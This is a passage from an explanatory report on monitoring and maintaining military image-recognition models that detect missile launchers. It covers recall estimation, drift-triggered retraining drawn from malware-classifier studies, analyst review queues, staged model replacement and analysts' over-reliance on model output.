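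Targeted sampling reduces labeling work by having annotators start with the images most likely to contain missed launchers. For example, a model might search 100,000 images containing 500 launchers, find 450 of them, and raise 995 false alarms. Analysts check all 1,445 alerts, which leaves 50 missed launchers among the other 98,555 images. Suppose 40 of these are among 5,000 images that scored just below the alert threshold, and the other ten are scattered through the remaining 93,555. If annotators label 1,000 images from each group, they will find about eight launchers in the first and most probably none in the second.

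If the annotators just added up the launchers they found, recall would be 450 out of 458, or 98 per cent. That is too high, because they searched only part of each group. To correct this, evaluators count each launcher found as one divided by the probability that its image was selected. The annotators labelled a fifth of the near misses, so the eight launchers found there count as 40. The estimate becomes 450 out of 490, or 92 per cent, close to the true figure of 90.

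The recall estimate is still very uncertain because of the low-scoring group. A single launcher found there would represent about 94 launchers and lower the estimate to 77 per cent. Finding none in 1,000 images is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with about 280 missed launchers in that group, which would put recall at only 58 per cent. A launcher under an unfamiliar kind of net would also end up in this group. Targeted sampling finds useful training examples with little labelling, but proving that a model misses very little takes much more.

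Another shortcut is to take launchers that intercepts or human sources have already located and count how many the model found. This avoids searching thousands of empty images. But a set built from intercepts contains too many launchers whose crews use their radios, and those crews may also be careless about camouflage.

### Retraining after an alarm

Once an alarm has gone off, developers have to decide whether to retrain. In August, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested whether alarms could replace a fixed schedule. They put malware from five Android families in date order, divided each family into batches of 50, and trained models to tell one family from another. Their preferred detector, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around most of a batch and raises an alarm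 if the share of files outside it changes too much in the next. These are average results for a small neural network:

| When the model was retrained | Accuracy | Batches that led to retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | None |
| At every batch | 96.7% | All |
| After a one-class alarm | 94.9% | About 35% |
| After a clustering alarm | 94.8% | About 42% |
| After an MMD alarm | 93.8% | About 31% |

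Retraining only after an alarm kept most of the benefit while using about a third of the resources. For an intelligence service, the reduction in labeling would matter more than the reduction in computing, because annotators would need to label only the batches that led to retraining.

The result may not hold as well in deployment. Berruz Chungata and colleagues state that they tuned the models on the test data, so the accuracy figures are upper bounds. They also chose the detectors' settings after comparing results. Each detector received batches from a single malware family, so someone had already sorted the files. The researchers didn't test retraining at every third batch regardless of alarms, which would have taken about the same resources. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the alarms came at good times to retrain.

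Retraining on wrong labels can be wasted effort. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran DroidEvolver, a malware detector that updates itself as new apps arrive, on apps from 2015 and 2016. Its F1 was around 0.6 to 0.7 when it learned from labels its own models had produced, and above 0.8 when it learned from correct labels. The gap appeared in the first month of testing.

*ADAPT* (2025) reports a self-labelling method that worked on five malware datasets and could be combined with expert labelling. However, a launcher detector retrained on its own labels would treat its most confident mistakes as its most reliable labels. If it confidently labelled a new type of launcher "lorry", each update would make that error harder to correct.

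Expert labels are safer but scarce. *Trident* (2026) describes expert labelling of selected new samples as the main defence against drift in malware detection, but says it is costly and slow. Amalapuram and colleagues found that a leading method's score over seven months of new Windows malware fell from 0.795 to 0.613 when only part of its training data was labelled, while their own method scored 0.810. They tested software, where similar files can stand in for one another more easily than photographs of two different sheds can.

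Chen and colleagues also found that a set of 20,000 features chosen in early 2015 worked about as well through 2021 as a set they refreshed every month, provided they retrained the model monthly on correct labels. If the same is true of other data, an agency with few staff should have them work on labels before redesigning the model's inputs.

### Passing doubtful cases to an analyst

A model can also abstain, leaving doubtful cases to a person. *DRMD* (2025) describes how malware systems quarantine files that the classifier would probably get wrong, for experts to inspect. A launcher detector could report a launcher when the score is above 0.9, report no launcher when it is below 0.1, and send everything in between to an analyst.

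The difficulty with abstention is the number of analysts it requires. It creates the most work when conditions are changing and analysts are busiest. Suppose 20,000 images arrive each day and 2 per cent fall between the thresholds. Five analysts who each review 80 images a day can handle these 400 doubtful cases. If the opponent then repaints its vehicles and the share rises to 6 per cent, there are 1,200 doubtful cases a day. The five analysts still clear only 400, so after a week the backlog is 5,600 images, or 14 days' work.

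Developers could shorten the queue by narrowing the gap between the thresholds, but the model would then decide more of the cases it is likely to get wrong. It is safer to rank the queue by the harm a mistake could do and report the images still in it as "not examined", so that no unexamined image appears on a map as an empty field.

Abstention based on confidence also fails when the model is wrong with high confidence. The Air Force target recogniser had 90 per cent confidence on data it mostly got wrong, so an 80 per cent threshold might have sent hardly any of those cases to a person. An input detector can help by sending whole batches from an unfamiliar sensor to analysts, whatever their confidence scores. Analysts should also receive a random sample of confident answers. If each of the five analysts spent 20 of their 80 daily reviews on this sample, together they would check 100 confident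 answers a day but have a quarter less capacity for doubtful ones.

### Replacing the model and keeping a way back

When an update is needed, developers have to learn from new data without letting in poison or losing what the old model did well. The following order puts the steps that are easiest to reverse first:

1. Quarantine the new data. Keep new images and labels out of the training set for a fixed time, so that corrections can arrive.
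2. Check provenance. Verify the signatures and ledger entries, and compare the amount of data from each supplier with earlier months.
3. Compare the data with the frozen baseline, separately for each supplier, region and sensor. Investigate any large change before training on it.
4. Train a candidate model and test it on protected cases, a labelled set that nobody uses for training.
5. Run the old and new models side by side on live images, but show analysts only the old model's output.
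6. Release the new model in stages, starting with one unit or region.
7. Keep the old model, its thresholds and the software that prepares its inputs ready to run. Record which version produced each detection.

Amalapuram and colleagues set a precedent for quarantine by holding new malware samples back for a fixed time before adding them to the data their model rehearses, because early labels are often wrong. But a model that loses 1.2 points of accuracy a month loses about that much during a one-month quarantine. An agency may want a faster route for urgent, well-confirmed changes, such as stripes on enemy trucks, but an attacker would try to use that route too.

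The protected cases should include winter scenes, rare launchers and known decoys, and the new model should have to pass the test for each group. Someone must also recheck the labels, because they can go out of date.

Running the old and new models on the same images reduces the number of labels needed to compare them. If both give the same answer on an image, they are both right or both wrong, so annotators need to label only the disagreements to find out which model makes fewer errors. Suppose the models disagree on 600 out of 100,000 images, and the new one is right on 380 of these. It makes 160 fewer errors. But if 40 of the 600 images show launchers, and the old model found 25 of them while the new one found 15, the new model raises fewer false alarms and misses ten more launchers, which may be worse overall. Launchers that both models miss won't appear among the disagreements.

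Solozobov describes running candidate models in parallel as standard practice at large payment processors, though the error rates of this practice are not known. Payment companies eventually learn about most fraud from customers, but an intelligence service would itself have to label the cases where the models disagree.

A staged release limits the damage from problems the earlier steps missed, but it gives only a rough measurement of recall. If the first region supplies 5,000 images at a base rate of 0.5 per cent, about 25 will show launchers. That is enough to detect a collapse in recall, but not a drop of three percentage points.

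Switching back to the old model may not solve the problem. The old model has become more outdated in the meantime, and it may have been replaced because it no longer worked. Switching back also doesn't correct reports that analysts have already written, but they can use the record of versions to find every report that relied on the faulty model and check it again.

### The analyst's judgement

US intelligence analysts work under *ICD 203*, a directive on analytic standards from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. *IC Analytic Standards* dates the standards to 2007 and notes that the director approved them again in 2015 and in June 2023. They require analysts to state their confidence in a judgement, explain the basis for it and flag sources of uncertainty. According to a research note from the National Intelligence University, the directive did not define the levels of confidence,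 so analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently.

A model's confidence score can't replace such a statement, because an analyst's confidence should also reflect how good the evidence is. If nobody has checked the detector against confirmed cases since March, or tested it in snow, the analyst should mention this as a source of uncertainty, even if the score is high.

Independent corroboration can justify more confidence in an alert. In the earlier example with a base rate of 0.5 per cent, 31 per cent of alerts were correct. Suppose an intercepted message is nine times as likely when a launcher is present as when none is. The intercept then raises the odds of a launcher from 31:69 to about 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent. This holds only if the intercept is independent of the alert, so a language model's summary of the same detection would not raise the probability.

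Analysts can also defer to the machine without noticing, as the targeter who kept clicking "accept" and the reported over-reliance on AI before the Minab strike both suggest. Deference also makes monitoring less reliable, because the override rate can fall either when the model improves or when analysts stop checking.

An agency can test how well analysts check the model's detections by planting false ones in their queue. If analysts catch 40 of 50 in one month and 20 of 50 three months later, their checking has got worse. The planted detections need to be as hard to judge as real ones, and someone must remove them before they reach a report. Analysts can also record their own judgement of an image before they see the model's answer. This takes longer, so an agency might require it only for a random sample and for detections that could lead to a strike. Labels made this way are better for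 retraining, because the model's answer hasn't influenced them.
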